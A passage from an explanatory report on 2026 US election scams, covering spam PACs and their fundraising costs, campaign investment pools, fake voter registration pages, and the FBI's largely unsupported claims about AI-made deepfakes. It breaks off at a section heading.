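He then took the article to The Bulwark, a political news and opinion site, which also received letters from lawyers, for Mothership and the Progressive Turnout Project. In *The Bulwark Killed an Investigation into Political Fundraising Spam* (Bonica, 2026), he wrote that the site's publisher, who is also a political consultant, had rejected the idea that standard industry practices needed scrutiny. The site offered to publish a heavily rewritten version, but he refused.

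Most of this account comes from Bonica, and Lehmann is openly on his side. An editor can have good reasons to drop an accurate article, so the dispute is weak evidence for or against the findings. More importantly, Bonica published his data and code, so the firms he criticised can check his work. He says that none of them identified an error in the underlying FEC records. Only the Progressive Turnout Project disputed any amounts.

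### The cost test on the Progressive Turnout Project

The Progressive Turnout Project belongs to a network of eight committees that share a treasurer. Together they had raised more than $390 million from individuals by the end of 2025. Bonica counted $249 million of the network's spending as fundraising, or about 64% of the amount raised. He counted about $100 million for field work, turnout programmes and the staff who ran them, $20 million for administration, and $20 million for direct support of Democratic candidates.

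The group's lawyers put fundraising at $177 million, which gives a share of 45%. About $48 million of the $72 million difference went on Facebook advertisements that the group had reported as "digital organizing". Bonica treated them as fundraising because he judged that nearly all of them worked as appeals for money. Other disputed payments went to firms that specialise in soliciting donations.

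The FBI's warning covers administrative costs as well as fundraising, so the table also adds Bonica's $20 million for administration to each count. In the middle row, only the Facebook advertisements change category.

| Who counts, and how | Fundraising | Fundraising share | Share with administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's lawyers | $177 million | 45% | 51% |
| The lawyers' figure plus the Facebook advertisements | $225 million | 58% | 63% |
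| Bonica | $249 million | 64% | 69% |

Two-thirds of the gap therefore results from how one kind of advertisement is labelled. The FEC lets committees describe their spending in their own words, and Bonica found the same service from the same supplier reported as fundraising, digital advertising, digital advocacy or digital organizing. An advertisement that criticises an opponent and ends with a donate button could reasonably fit more than one of these labels. Bonica says he gave committees the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous items such as postage, printing and staff.

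The lawyers also said that more than half of the group's budget went to voter contact. Subtracting their figure for fundraising and Bonica's figure for administration leaves about 49% of receipts for everything else, including support for candidates. The claim is therefore a slight overstatement at best, unless the lawyers used a different total.

By either count, a donor who followed the FBI's advice would have found that about half or more of the money went to costs, and might have suspected a scam. But even by Bonica's figures, the network spent about $100 million on field work and turnout, which a sham committee would have no reason to do. The test gives a donor a reason to choose another committee, but little basis for reporting this one to the FBI.

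### Republican-aligned committees

Bonica's sample covers only one party, so it can't show which party has more of these committees. He wrote that Republicans had adopted the same tactics first and had since lost support from small and medium-sized donors, who gave the party less in 2024, a presidential election year, than in 2022. He blames the messages, but giving could have fallen for other reasons. WinRed files the same kind of detailed reports as ActBlue, so a similar study of Republican donors should be possible.

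The broadest evidence on Republican-aligned committees is older and comes from press reports. Li listed 46 committees that news outlets and campaign finance groups had accused of being scam PACs, drawing on more than 30 of their reports. Many had names that referred to veterans, police officers or diseases and had no obvious party, but those with a clear political leaning overwhelmingly claimed to be Republican or conservative. The 46 raised $57 million in the 2018 election cycle. This total is not comparable with the $1.4 billion in Bonica's study, because Bonica counted every committee that fitted his criteria over nine years, while Li counted only committees that reporters had accused of enriching insiders, over two years. Li's list also depends on where journalists chose to look.

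One committee, the Tea Party Leadership Fund, had raised $6.7 million since 2013. It spent roughly 86% of that on consulting firms that helped it raise money, including one owned by its treasurer.

The Conservative Majority Fund spent even less on politics. In a 2019 investigation, ProPublica and Politico found that the committee had raised $2.8 million from more than 30,000 donors in the second half of 2012. Its callers told people that it was hiring investigators to show that Barack Obama was ineligible to be president. In August it spent $371,000 on a television advertisement that ran briefly on cable and urged viewers to call the committee, where staff would ask them for a donation. After that, the committee spent money only on fundraising.

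The television advertisement raises the same problem as the Progressive Turnout Project's Facebook advertisements. An accountant could classify it as political communication, but its main use was to bring in donors. This classification hardly affects the conclusion about the Conservative Majority Fund, because Porter's office reported that only $48,400 of the nearly $10 million the fund raised between 2012 and 2019, about half of 1%, went to candidates and political committees. The fund's operator later went to prison for wire fraud.

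The FEC's *PAC Table 3a Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026) gives more recent but narrower figures. It lists how much each super PAC spent in 2025 and how much of that went on independent expenditures, which are payments, made without coordinating with a campaign, for messages that call for a candidate's election or defeat. Alabama Christian Conservatives spent about 98% of its $210,239 on independent expenditures. Law Enforcement for a Safer America PAC, which is on Li's list, spent about 8% of its $2.66 million on them. The table does not show what the other 92% bought, and a super PAC can properly pay for work that does not count as an independent expenditure. A low percentage is also less surprising in a year with no federal general election. A donor would need to read the committee's itemised payments before drawing any conclusion.

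### What the FEC can and cannot do

The FEC can publish a committee's reports, ask about missing information and seek civil penalties for false statements or illegal contributions, but it cannot require a committee to spend a minimum share of donations on politics. As Porter's office explained, a committee independent of any candidate, party, company or union may pay 90% of its donations to suppliers that its operator controls, if it reports the payments. The committee must name each supplier but need not disclose who owns the supplier or how much work it did. That omission matters because the FEC regards large payments to related suppliers as one of two marks of a scam PAC. The other is high operating costs that leave little for the promised cause.

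Federal election law forbids people from collecting donations by posing as representatives of a candidate or party, but it does not forbid posing as another PAC. A separate rule on damaging misrepresentation applies only to candidates and people who work for them. Courts have also limited the commission's power over committees that trade on candidates' names, according to Li.

Porter proposed two bills in 2023. The Stop Scam PACs Act, which she introduced with the Texas Republican Dan Crenshaw, would have extended the ban on impersonation to all PACs and removed the need to prove damage. All the FEC's commissioners, from both parties, had endorsed its wording in 2022. The SCAM PAC Act would have barred independent committees from paying businesses with financial or family ties to their operators unless the committees spent most of their money on legitimate purposes. The dispute over Facebook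 advertisements might then have become a legal one, since a committee's label for its spending could decide whether it met that requirement. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

During the 2026 campaign, the commission could not open investigations or impose penalties because the law requires at least four of its six members to do so, and it had only two (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*, 2026). Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the commission had lost its quorum 19 months earlier, after resignations and President Trump's dismissal of a Democratic commissioner. More than 300 enforcement matters had piled up since April 2025. About a third of them were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, so some committees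 may escape punishment.

Staff continued to process and publish financial reports and to flag problems such as excessive contributions, so donors could still look up a committee during the campaign. However, a complaint about a committee was unlikely to result in action before the election.

*Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee voted along party lines on 1 December to advance two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December. Before that vote, the campaign reform group Issue One released a statement, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, urging the restored commission to clear the backlog. With four commissioners, two from each party, a single member could still block any investigation or penalty.

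### Rules on the donation platforms

A donation platform can act faster than Congress because it can refuse to process a committee's payments. Shortly after the Mothership analysis appeared, ActBlue announced new rules, which took effect on 20 August 2025. According to Bonica's article on older donors, the rules prohibit "aggressive, unethical, or deceptive fundraising behavior that abuses donor trust" and give ActBlue grounds to remove offenders. They forbid committees to impersonate candidates and require them to verify any promise to match donations. These two requirements address the lies most likely to matter to donors, regardless of how much a committee spends on fundraising.

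In the four months after the rules changed, donations to spam PACs were 33% higher than in the same period of 2023, the previous year without a federal general election. Donations might have risen even more without the rules, and the figure does not show how many committees stopped promising fake donation matches. Bonica's accounts of the reforms cover only ActBlue, and it is unclear whether WinRed made similar changes. Neither platform can police a committee that collects cheques by post or takes payments through its own website.

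## How a campaign investment pool works

People who give to a political committee, honest or not, expect no money back, but the organiser of a campaign investment pool offers supporters a guaranteed profit after the candidate wins. The organiser also offers them a larger share of the payout if they recruit others, according to the FBI's October alert. In its 2024 alert, the FBI wrote that the pool "is guaranteed to grow". Neither alert gives a rate of return or a typical payment, so the sums below are only illustrations.

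### A guarantee that depends on an election

A return that depends on who wins is not guaranteed. Suppose a supporter pays $200 for a promised $300 if the candidate wins. If the candidate has an even chance, the promise is worth $150 on average, less than the supporter paid. Even if the organiser were honest, the candidate would need a better than two-in-three chance of winning for the deal to be worth taking.

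Supporters may miss this because, at least in the FBI's summary, the payout comes "after" the candidate wins, not "if" they win, and "after" sounds like a payment date to someone who is sure of victory.

Guarantees are common in investment fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal investment regulator, lists a Florida case in which operators sold stakes in "virtual concierge machines" with supposedly guaranteed returns of 300% to 500% over four years. Those buyers could ask how the machines were performing, but members of a campaign pool have no business to check on and can only follow the candidate's standing in the polls.

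### Why a real campaign cannot pay a return

A campaign contribution is a gift. The campaign spends it on staff, travel and advertising, and often has little left by polling day. Winning gives the candidate an office and a salary, but the campaign earns no profit to share. A winner who used the office to reward investors would risk a bribery charge.

The U.S. Code (2018) also bars anyone from converting campaign contributions to personal use. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Personal use*, spending is personal if it covers an expense that would exist even without the campaign or the duties of office. A supporter's rent is such an expense, so paying supporters a profit to spend as they like appears to break the rule. A lawyer might argue that the debt to investors exists only because of the campaign, but even if that argument succeeded, it would not provide the money to pay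 them.

The Federal Election Commission says campaigns can give leftover money to charities, party committees, and state and local candidates, among others. The rules don't treat supporters as owners of that money. A campaign can refund a contribution, such as one above the legal limit, but the donor gets back no more than they gave.

An organiser might claim to run the pool through a super PAC instead. The Congressional Research Service notes that the personal-use rules cover candidates' committees and do not necessarily apply to other committees. That weakens the legal objection, but a super PAC makes no profit from a victory either.

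### Lawful loans and election bets

People can lawfully lend money to a campaign. Candidates often lend to their own, and banks may lend on ordinary commercial terms. Another individual may lend too, but the law treats the loan as a contribution until the campaign repays it, so it counts towards the limit of $3,500 per election for 2026. The campaign must report the loan to the FEC and owes the money whether the candidate wins or loses. The campaign pays any interest from its own funds, which usually come from other people's donations.

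People can also bet on elections. Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, began offering contracts on US elections in 2024 after winning a court case against its regulator. A contract might cost 40 cents and pay $1 if a candidate wins. The 60-cent profit comes from a trader who took the other side, and the campaign receives nothing. Buyers know they will lose their stake if the candidate loses.

The pool's organiser tells supporters that their money is helping the candidate, and promises them a fixed return, as with a loan, and a payout on election night, as with a bet, a combination that no lawful loan or bet offers.

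### The arithmetic of the promise

If 100 people each pay $200 for a promised gain of 50%, the pool holds $20,000 and the organiser owes $30,000. The shortfall is $10,000 if the organiser has left all the money in the bank. If the money went to the campaign, the pool is empty and the shortfall is $30,000.

The organiser could fill that gap with the payments of 150 new members, but would then owe them $45,000. Paying them would take another 225 members. Each round has to be 50% larger than the one before, and the members of the last round lose all the money they paid in.

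Recruitment targets make the pool grow faster. If one founder recruits three people, each of them recruits three more, and so on, the tenth generation needs 59,049 new people. Two generations later the pool has 797,161 members. The average House district had about 761,000 people at the 2020 census, including children and the other candidate's voters. About two-thirds of the pool's members are always in the newest generation and have recruited nobody.

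The offer of a larger share for recruiters fails for a similar reason. If 100 members each pay $200 into a pool with a fixed payout of $30,000, each would receive $300. If 100 more join, an equal share falls to $150, which is less than each member paid. A recruiter can gain only at someone else's expense, because the only new money comes from the newcomers. If the organiser gives the recruiter $50 of a newcomer's $200, only $150 remains towards the $300 the newcomer expects, so the organiser can keep the promise only as long as later payers fund earlier ones.

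### How the pool differs from Ponzi and pyramid schemes

In a Ponzi scheme, the operator claims to run a profitable business and pays early investors with money from later ones. The Georgia Sun (2020) explains that these quick payments lead people to believe in the business. First Liberty, a Georgia lender, told investors that it was using their money to make short-term, high-interest loans. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the SEC's complaint, about 80% of the payments to investors from 2021 onwards came from new investors' money.

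In a pyramid scheme, members pay to join and earn money by recruiting others, whose payments pass up the chain. The organizers don't have to pretend that an investment has succeeded.

| | Ponzi scheme | Pyramid scheme | Campaign investment pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed source of the return | A business or investment | Recruitment | The candidate's victory |
| Must members recruit? | No | Yes, to earn money | No, but recruiting raises their promised share |
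| When the first payment is due | Usually within months | As recruits join | After the election |
| What usually ends it | New money runs out | Recruits run out | The election |

The payment date makes the pool much easier to run than a Ponzi scheme, whose operator has to keep finding money for investors and often has to produce convincing paperwork. Prosecutors alleged in an indictment that Abidi, who raised money for a cryptocurrency firm, sent investors fictitious account statements and paid them supposed trading profits out of other people's principal, The Daily Hodl (2026) reported. A missed payment can also expose the fraud. The Georgia Sun described the SEC's case against Dean Alford, a former Georgia lawmaker who raised at least $23 million with promissory notes and reportedly missed interest payments in 2019.

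A pool's organiser owes members nothing before the November election, so the organiser can keep the whole $20,000 without missing a payment and needs new members only to steal more. A pool that never pays anyone is theft, but not strictly a Ponzi scheme. The FBI did not say whether any organiser has paid early members. An organiser who has paid nobody has no satisfied investors to show to new ones, and has to rely on members who recruit friends before receiving anything themselves.

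If the candidate loses, the organiser can claim that the investment failed too. If the candidate wins, members expect their money, so the organiser can disappear or invent a fee that they must pay before collecting.

### The closest documented cases

No agency or news outlet appears to have reported a prosecution of a campaign investment pool, although court files may contain one. The most similar scheme is the sale of "Trump Bucks", worthless notes, cards and certificates that sellers said would become valuable once Donald Trump returned to office.

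In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed indictments of two citizens of North Macedonia, Goran Spiridonov and Kristina Janeva. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Foreign Nationals Charged With Fraudulently Using The Trump Name* says that they and others told buyers that their purchases would help fund Trump's re-election campaign. Spiridonov allegedly claimed that buyers could exchange one product, the "Patriot Eagle", for $10,000 when Trump won. Prosecutors say the scheme has taken hundreds of thousands of dollars since at least 2023 and that many of the victims are older people. Both defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and no court has tested the allegations.

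This case closely resembles the FBI's description because buyers thought their purchases supported a candidate and would pay out if the candidate won. But they bought objects rather than shares in a common fund, and prosecutors did not allege that buyers earned more by recruiting others.

Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) investigated the trade in early 2024. Its reporters found 88 websites selling "Trump cards" and similar products, and identified 69 people who posted offers for the cards in closed Telegram groups. About two-thirds of those people were in the Macedonian city of Veles. Some advertisements used deepfake video of Trump. All the products the reporters examined carried a notice that they were souvenirs, which a seller could cite as a defence. Pool organisers could not use that defence, because they deliver nothing that could pass for a souvenir.

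One buyer, Ann Bratton, an 86-year-old from the Nashville area, paid about $6,000 for 20 cards, each supposedly loaded with $200,000, and expected to collect $4 million. Cash machines rejected the cards. Bratton told RFE/RL that she had spent well over $30,000 in a year trying to cash out. She had not gone to the authorities because she still hoped to recover some of the money. The supposed support staff had just asked her for another $400.

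The wait for an election also delays complaints. In 2023, Print & Promo Marketing quoted a former FBI agent as saying that Trump Bucks buyers would not realise they had lost their money while they were still waiting for the 2024 result. Some found out sooner. John Amann told NBC News that his bank had refused to cash the $2,200 worth of Trump Bucks and similar items he had bought, according to NBC Washington. A woman in Madison, Georgia, took far longer. WSB-TV reported that in April 2026 she showed sheriff's deputies bags of Trump memorabilia and described losses going back to 2020. Trump lost one election and won another during those six years, and his 2020 defeat did not end the trade because sellers could promise the payout for his next victory.

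Trump's 2024 victory gave scammers a new way to charge people who already owned Trump coins. Soon after the election, an Alabama woman asked the operators of a Telegram account about cashing in her coins, according to *Alabama woman loses $152K as crypto scams target Trump supporters* (Collymore, 2025). They told her that she qualified for a $13 million rebate and charged her about $152,000 in transaction fees. She went to the police, and the FBI had the cryptocurrency exchange Binance freeze the money, which was still in federal custody in March 2025.

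Investigators were slow here too. RFE/RL later reported that prosecutors in North Macedonia opened a preliminary investigation in March 2024, a week after the broadcaster's report. The American indictments became public 26 months later, long after the election on which the payout supposedly depended.

Other investment frauds have involved politics without promising a return on campaign money. First Liberty's president, Edwin Brant Frost IV, told investors that he was making business loans. He raised at least $140 million from at least 300 investors and spent more than $570,000 of it on political contributions, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General. The Daily Beast reported that prosecutors had charged David Schamens, the treasurer of a pro-Trump PAC, with running a Ponzi scheme that took nearly $7 million, though the charge does not make the PAC itself an investment pool.

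In December 2025 NASAA, the association of state regulators, published an advisory on impersonation scams, including emails in which a famous politician seems to recommend a can't-miss investment. A campaign investment pool differs from these scams because it presents the politician's campaign itself as the investment.

### How common such pools may be

Pools may be more common than the lack of a known prosecution suggests. Victims may not have reported them because they are still waiting for a payout or are embarrassed at having recruited their friends. Prosecutors could have charged an organiser with ordinary wire fraud without mentioning a campaign pool in the headline. The FBI may also have unpublished complaints.

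Still, pools are likely to be less common than fake donation appeals, because an impostor who asks for a gift does not have to explain where a profit will come from. On 24 December 2024, a scammer in Nigeria emailed a victim while posing as a co-chair of the Trump-Vance Inaugural Committee, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Two days later the victim sent 250,300 USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar. The department does not mention any promised return. A pool may appeal more to people who would never give that much away but would invest it, as Bratton thought she was doing.

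The campaign investment pool is therefore a plausible fraud, and a closely similar scheme has gone to court, but the public record gives no basis for estimating how many pools exist. The FBI listed it first in both alerts, but did not say that the order reflected frequency. If anyone ran a pool during the 2026 campaign, its members would not have expected payment until after the election on 3 November, so many of them may not have complained yet.

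## How fake voter registration pages collect personal data

The fourth scheme in the FBI's alert collects victims' personal data through a page that looks like a state election website, and any financial loss comes later.

### From the text message to the copied page

The scam starts with a message that makes people worry about their right to vote. CBS News' *Maryland voters warned of fake voter registration texts* quotes one that circulated in Baltimore County in 2024. It opened with "URGENT", told recipients that "public records show you're not registered" at their address, and asked them to click. Maryland's election board had heard from only a handful of recipients and knew of no victims, but said it had noticed the scam nationwide.

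An address makes such a text look official, though it is little evidence of who sent it. *False Claims of Hacked Voter Information Likely Intended to Sow Distrust* (2024), by the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, describes people using voter records as false proof that hackers had broken into election systems. Scammers can get the same records, since "most voter registration information is available to the public", according to the two agencies, as reported by SecurityWeek.

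A fake registration page needs a link that looks right at a glance. Scammers often slightly alter a genuine domain name, as the FBI (2025) explained in an alert about copies of IC3's own website. Only government bodies can register a .gov domain, so a fake site's address usually ends in something else. Copying the page is easy because anyone can save a public website's text, logo and layout. When the victim submits the form, the scammer receives the data and could then forward the victim to the real state site. A victim who finds a valid registration there may feel reassured and think no more about it.

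Nobody appears to have measured how many people follow links to fake registration pages, but a lawful experiment gives some idea. Sweeney and Visnaw's *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters* describes how a Harvard laboratory texted people in 2024 whose registrations were inactive or faced removal. The links ended in .cc, not .gov, and forwarded people to the official state site so that the researchers could count visits. In Rhode Island, 3,625 texts led to 1,825 visits, or about 50 per 100 texts. In Ohio, 119,045 texts led to 24,065 visits, or about 20 per 100. Fewer people than that visited, since one person can open a link several times, and opening a page is a smaller step than typing in an identity number. Still, many recipients evidently opened an unfamiliar address from a text they had not expected.

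### What the form adds to public records

A fake voter registration page can ask for identity numbers without looking unusual, because genuine forms ask for them too. A genuine form asks for a name, home address and date of birth. The federal Help America Vote Act of 2002 also requires applicants to give a driver's licence number or, if they have no licence, the last four digits of their Social Security number, though people who have neither can still register. States ask for similar details when voters update their records. In Ocean State Media's *Why Rhode Island Secretary of State Gregg Amore’s office sent every voter*, Amore told voters they could correct their details online by entering a driver's licence or state ID number.

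Much of the rest is already public. The Ohio voter file that Sweeney and Visnaw used gives each voter's name, home address, date of birth and registration status. Rhode Island's file gives the year of birth and, for voters who supplied one, a phone number. States generally keep driver's licence and Social Security numbers out of the public files.

| Information | Does a genuine form ask for it? | Is it in the public voter file? | What a thief gains from the fake form |
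|---|---|---|---|
| Name and home address | Yes | Yes | Confirmation that the details are current |
| Date of birth | Yes | Full date in Ohio, year in Rhode Island | The full date, where the file lacks it |
| Phone number | Often, but usually optional | In Rhode Island, if the voter gave one | A number whose owner answers messages |
| Driver's licence number | Yes | No | The number of an identity document |
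| Last four digits of Social Security number | Yes, if the applicant has no licence | No | Digits that many companies use to check identity |
| Full Social Security number | Not in most states | No | The key number for a credit application |
| Bank or card details | No | No | A direct route to the victim's money |

A thief could have downloaded or bought most of what a victim types into a fake registration page. Only one or two fields give the thief something new, and even the last four digits of a Social Security number are useful. In numbers issued before mid-2011, those four are the hardest to guess because the first three digits depend on where the person applied.

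A scammer can also ask for information that the real form doesn't require. Anyone who has registered before would see a request for bank account details as a clear sign of fraud, but a first-time voter may not know what to expect.

Stolen data makes the follow-up frauds in the FBI's alert more convincing, because a caller who can recite someone's licence number and date of birth is much easier to mistake for a bank or government employee. The scammer can also sell the records, as the broker in Mexico did with the contact details of elderly Americans. No public case appears to trace data from a fake registration page to a particular loan or sale, so this account of how the data is used relies on the FBI's description and on what criminals do with personal data from other sources.

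The stolen details might also let a thief change the victim's registration, since Rhode Island's site accepts an ID number to make changes. The FBI did not mention this risk in its alert.

### Why people believe the message

States must keep their voter rolls accurate by removing people who have died, moved away or lost the right to vote. Many states first mark a doubtful registration as inactive, often because the post office has returned a letter. Inactive voters are still on the roll but may have to supply more information before voting. Sweeney and Visnaw counted 43,766 inactive voters in Rhode Island in December 2023, about 6% of the list. In June 2024, Ohio officials announced that they would remove nearly 159,000 registrations and published the names and addresses online. Anyone could then have used that list to send those people accurate or fraudulent warnings.

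A fake email in July 2026 asked Rhode Island voters to confirm their information. They had particular reason to take it seriously because the state had recently made the same request by mail. According to the Rhode Island Department of State's *Voter List Maintenance Mailing*, the state wrote to every registered voter in November 2025 and was sending a second letter by February. The second letter asked recipients to return a form "to keep your voter registration active". Secretary of State Gregg Amore said that thousands of people had called or gone online to change their details.

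A genuine registration problem can also arise shortly before an election. A week before the midterms, nearly 7,000 voters in Fulton County, Georgia, faced challenges to their residency, and many did not know it (Proctor, 2026, *Fulton election office reviews residency of nearly 7,000 voters*). On 2 November, the day before the election, a settlement between civil rights advocates and local officials allowed roughly 7,000 of them to cast regular ballots (Proctor, 2026, *Fulton County election board clears 7,000 challenged voters*). A text telling these voters in late October that their registration was in question would have been accurate, though out of date a week later.

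Lawful groups also send texts like these, which can look just like a scam. The Harvard text to Ohio voters greeted people by first name, warned that the state would remove their registration "unless you act now", and gave a link that did not end in .gov. The researchers had obtained the phone numbers from data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. The main visible difference from a scam was a closing line naming the Harvard laboratory, which a scammer could have copied.

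Lists used for lawful texts also go out of date. The researchers took their Ohio records from the 1 June file and sent the texts on 3 July, so anyone who had updated their registration in between received a false alarm. They also acknowledged that a phone number might be wrong, shared or reassigned. A group that compares a commercial mailing list with a voter file may tell some registered voters who have moved or changed their names that they are not registered.

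That may or may not explain another text from 2024, which CyberGuy's *Voter beware* quotes: "We have you in our records as not registered to vote." The text linked to a site called All-Vote, and Pennsylvania officials warned at the time that criminals might use the campaign for phishing. The wording doesn't show whether the sender wanted to steal data or had a poor list, because a registered voter would receive the same false statement either way.

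Ignoring every such text would make voters only slightly less likely to update their registrations. In Ohio, 5% of those who received the Harvard text updated their registrations by Election Day, compared with 4% of those who did not receive it. In Rhode Island, the figures were 10% and 9% after the researchers excluded updates made by officials. The Rhode Island difference was not statistically significant. The ethics board had required the researchers to text everyone they could reach, so there was no random control group, and other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

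### Deadlines and late "register now" messages

Federal law bars states from closing registration more than 30 days before an election, according to *Voter Registration Deadlines* (2026) by the Movement Advancement Project, a research organisation. The earliest possible deadline for the midterms was 4 October, 11 days before the FBI published its alert. In January, the organisation calculated that 47% of eligible voters lived in states with deadlines 16 to 30 days before an election, 15% in states with later deadlines, and 38% in states that allow registration on Election Day. When the alert appeared, the deadlines in the first group of states had passed or were at most three days away.

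Registration deadlines varied widely by state. The dates below come from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Mississippi Voter Info* (2026) and its page for South Dakota, the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Voter Registration Deadline*, and BallotReady's *Voter Registration Deadlines Across the United States*. The last column leaves out special rules for groups such as military voters.

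| State | Ordinary deadline | On 15 October | Options after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 30 days before the election | Passed | None |
| Arizona | 5 October | Passed | None |
| North Carolina | 9 October | Passed | In person during early voting |
| South Dakota | 15 days before the election | Four days left | None |
| California | 19 October, online | Four days left | In person, including on Election Day |

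Mississippi had closed registration for the midterms by 25 October, so a text offering it to a voter there that day was wrong, whatever the sender's motive. Californians could still register on that date, but only in person, so an online form would have been useless for that election. On 3 November, 21 states and Washington, D.C., were still registering voters, according to *Map of states where you can still register to vote* (Skinner, 2026). North Dakota is the only state that does not require registration, according to Ballotpedia's *Voter registration deadlines, 2026*, so a warning that someone there is "not registered" makes no sense at any time.

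An offer of online registration after the deadline deserves more suspicion than an earlier one, though the sender may be a careless campaigner. Scammers still have a reason to make the offer, because a licence number is worth as much to them on 2 November as on 2 October. A suggestion to check an existing registration is reasonable on any date. The FBI's alert did not mention deadlines, though doing so could have given voters a simple test.

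### The Rhode Island warnings

On 24 July 2026, the Rhode Island Department of State (2026) warned all voters about an email with the subject line "2026 Vote RI Gov Information Verification". The email asked recipients to review their voter information and click a link to confirm or update it. The department called the email phishing and told people to delete it.

The sender's address appeared to end in the state's .gov domain. The department said the address was not authorised but "displays as" official, which suggests it was forged. Email software lets senders put a false address in the "from" line, and mail providers catch only some of the fakes. Two weeks earlier, a Rhode Island Department of State (2026) press release about a letter from the Justice Department had directed readers to an election website with the same domain name, so a careful voter who compared the two would have found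 a match.

The department did not say who had sent the email, how many people had received it or what the linked page asked for. It also did not report that anyone had lost data. The label "phishing" is a reasonable inference from the forged address and the request to click.

The second warning, on 17 September, was about a text message. According to the Rhode Island Department of State's *News and Events*, the text purported to be about voter registration and asked recipients to confirm their identity for their voter record. News Radio 920's *RI Department Of State Warns Voters About Suspicious Registration Text* (2026) reported that the state had not authorised the text, but did not name a sender or any victims. The department issued this warning as a scam alert too, but called the text "suspicious", where it had called the July email "phishing". Private groups can lawfully contact voters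 without the state's permission, so the sender may have been clumsy rather than criminal, though a request to confirm an identity is harder to explain innocently than a reminder to register.

Both messages differ slightly from the FBI's description. According to the state's summary, they asked people to verify a record rather than telling them they were unregistered. This approach may fool more people, since most registered voters would doubt a claim that they had never registered but could easily believe that a record needed checking.

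On 31 October 2024, the FEC (2024) reported that a "malicious actor" had sent emails in its name titled "Update Your Voter Registration Now!" The FEC does not register voters. The sender's domain contained "gov" but ended in .com, so following the FEC's advice to check the return address would have exposed the fake. That check would not have exposed the Rhode Island email. The FEC did not identify the sender or report any stolen data.

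No state appears to have announced a confirmed theft through a fake registration page in 2026. AARP, the organisation for older Americans, lists bogus registration sites in *4 Common Election Scams to Avoid This Year*, but only as something criminals "may" use. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none occurred, because states learn about messages linking to these pages mainly from suspicious recipients, who are the least likely to have filled in the form.

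### Check Point's counts of new domains and exposed logins

The largest numbers in press coverage of fake election sites come from Check Point, which sells cybersecurity products. In January 2026, its researchers found about 1,300 newly registered domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (1 June 2026). Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* gives a second count, for 13 April to 14 May, of about 1,140 "election" domains and about 4,000 "vote" domains.

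Registering a domain reserves a name, usually for a few dollars a year. Candidates, county officials, campaign groups and journalists need new domains before an election, and speculators buy names they hope to resell. A basic keyword search would also catch domains with no connection to politics, because "selection" contains "election" and "devoted" contains "vote". Check Point cautioned that the registrations do not prove malicious activity, but said they add to the number of sites that someone could later use for phishing, fake donation pages or other deception.

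The two counts don't show a clear surge either. Between two periods of almost equal length, "vote" domains rose by about a third, but "election" domains fell by about 12%. Neither article compares the totals with an earlier midterm year, which would show whether 2026 was unusual. Neither gives the number of these domains that later hosted a copied government page, which would be a more useful figure. A company that sells protection against phishing benefits when people worry about it, which is a reason to be careful with headlines that treat the counts as a measure of fraud, though not to doubt the counts themselves.

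Check Point also found exposed login details, roughly 9,500 linked to ActBlue, 6,500 linked to WinRed and a smaller number linked to the federal government's public services website. These are better evidence of harm than the domains, because each stolen password belongs to someone. But the totals do not show that anyone broke into ActBlue or WinRed, since criminals often collect passwords from infected computers or fake login pages and sort them by the site they open. The totals also do not show how many passwords still worked or whether anyone used them to take money. The ActBlue and WinRed figures concern donation accounts, so they do not measure how many people have filled in a fake state voter registration form.

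### False polling places in Fulton County

On Election Day, some voters in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, received texts about changes to their polling places. The county said it had not sent them. Charles (2026) reported in *Here We Go Again* that it was unclear how many people had received the texts. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said "a few voters" had reported misleading texts, according to 95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026).

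These texts were a different kind of deception, since neither report mentions a link or a request for personal data. The danger was that people would go to the wrong place and perhaps give up on voting. If the sender lied to stop qualified people from voting, the texts fall under the FBI's separate alert on election crimes.

Intent is hard to establish here, as it is with scam PACs. Polling places do move, and flooding forced some in Florida to relocate before this election. A campaign with an old list could have sent Fulton voters the wrong address by mistake, and neither the county nor Raffensperger said who was responsible. A scammer could combine the two deceptions by adding a link to a copied polling place lookup page, which would routinely ask for a name and date of birth, but neither official source described such a text.

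## What AI-generated content added to these schemes

The main addition to the FBI's 2026 alert is a two-sentence passage on artificial intelligence. The FBI wrote that scammers use AI to make voices, images and messages highly realistic when they pose as candidates, campaigns, government bodies and people the victim trusts. It added that this realism makes the schemes harder to detect and victims more likely to lose money or personal data.

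One recording of a cloned voice asking for a donation would prove that a scammer had used AI. Showing that AI made losses more likely would require comparing similar people who received AI-made and ordinary messages, because a person who fell for one might have fallen for the other too. The FBI cited no cases and no such comparison. Its passage on AI comes before its list of the four schemes, and its descriptions of them don't mention AI, so readers can't tell whether agents had found AI in fake donation appeals, in voter registration texts or only in other kinds of fraud.

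Some headlines went further than the FBI's alert. According to Markovic's headline, scammers were already cloning candidates' voices. *FBI warns of torrent of scams and deepfakes* (Collins, 2026) includes the words "torrent" and "deepfakes", which do not appear in the alert. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Markovic also quoted Max Gannon of Cofense, which sells protection against phishing, as saying that AI had "erased the clumsy mistakes" that once gave these scams away. Gannon was describing what scammers can now do, and did not mention any candidate whose voice had been cloned.

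### The FBI's other warnings about AI

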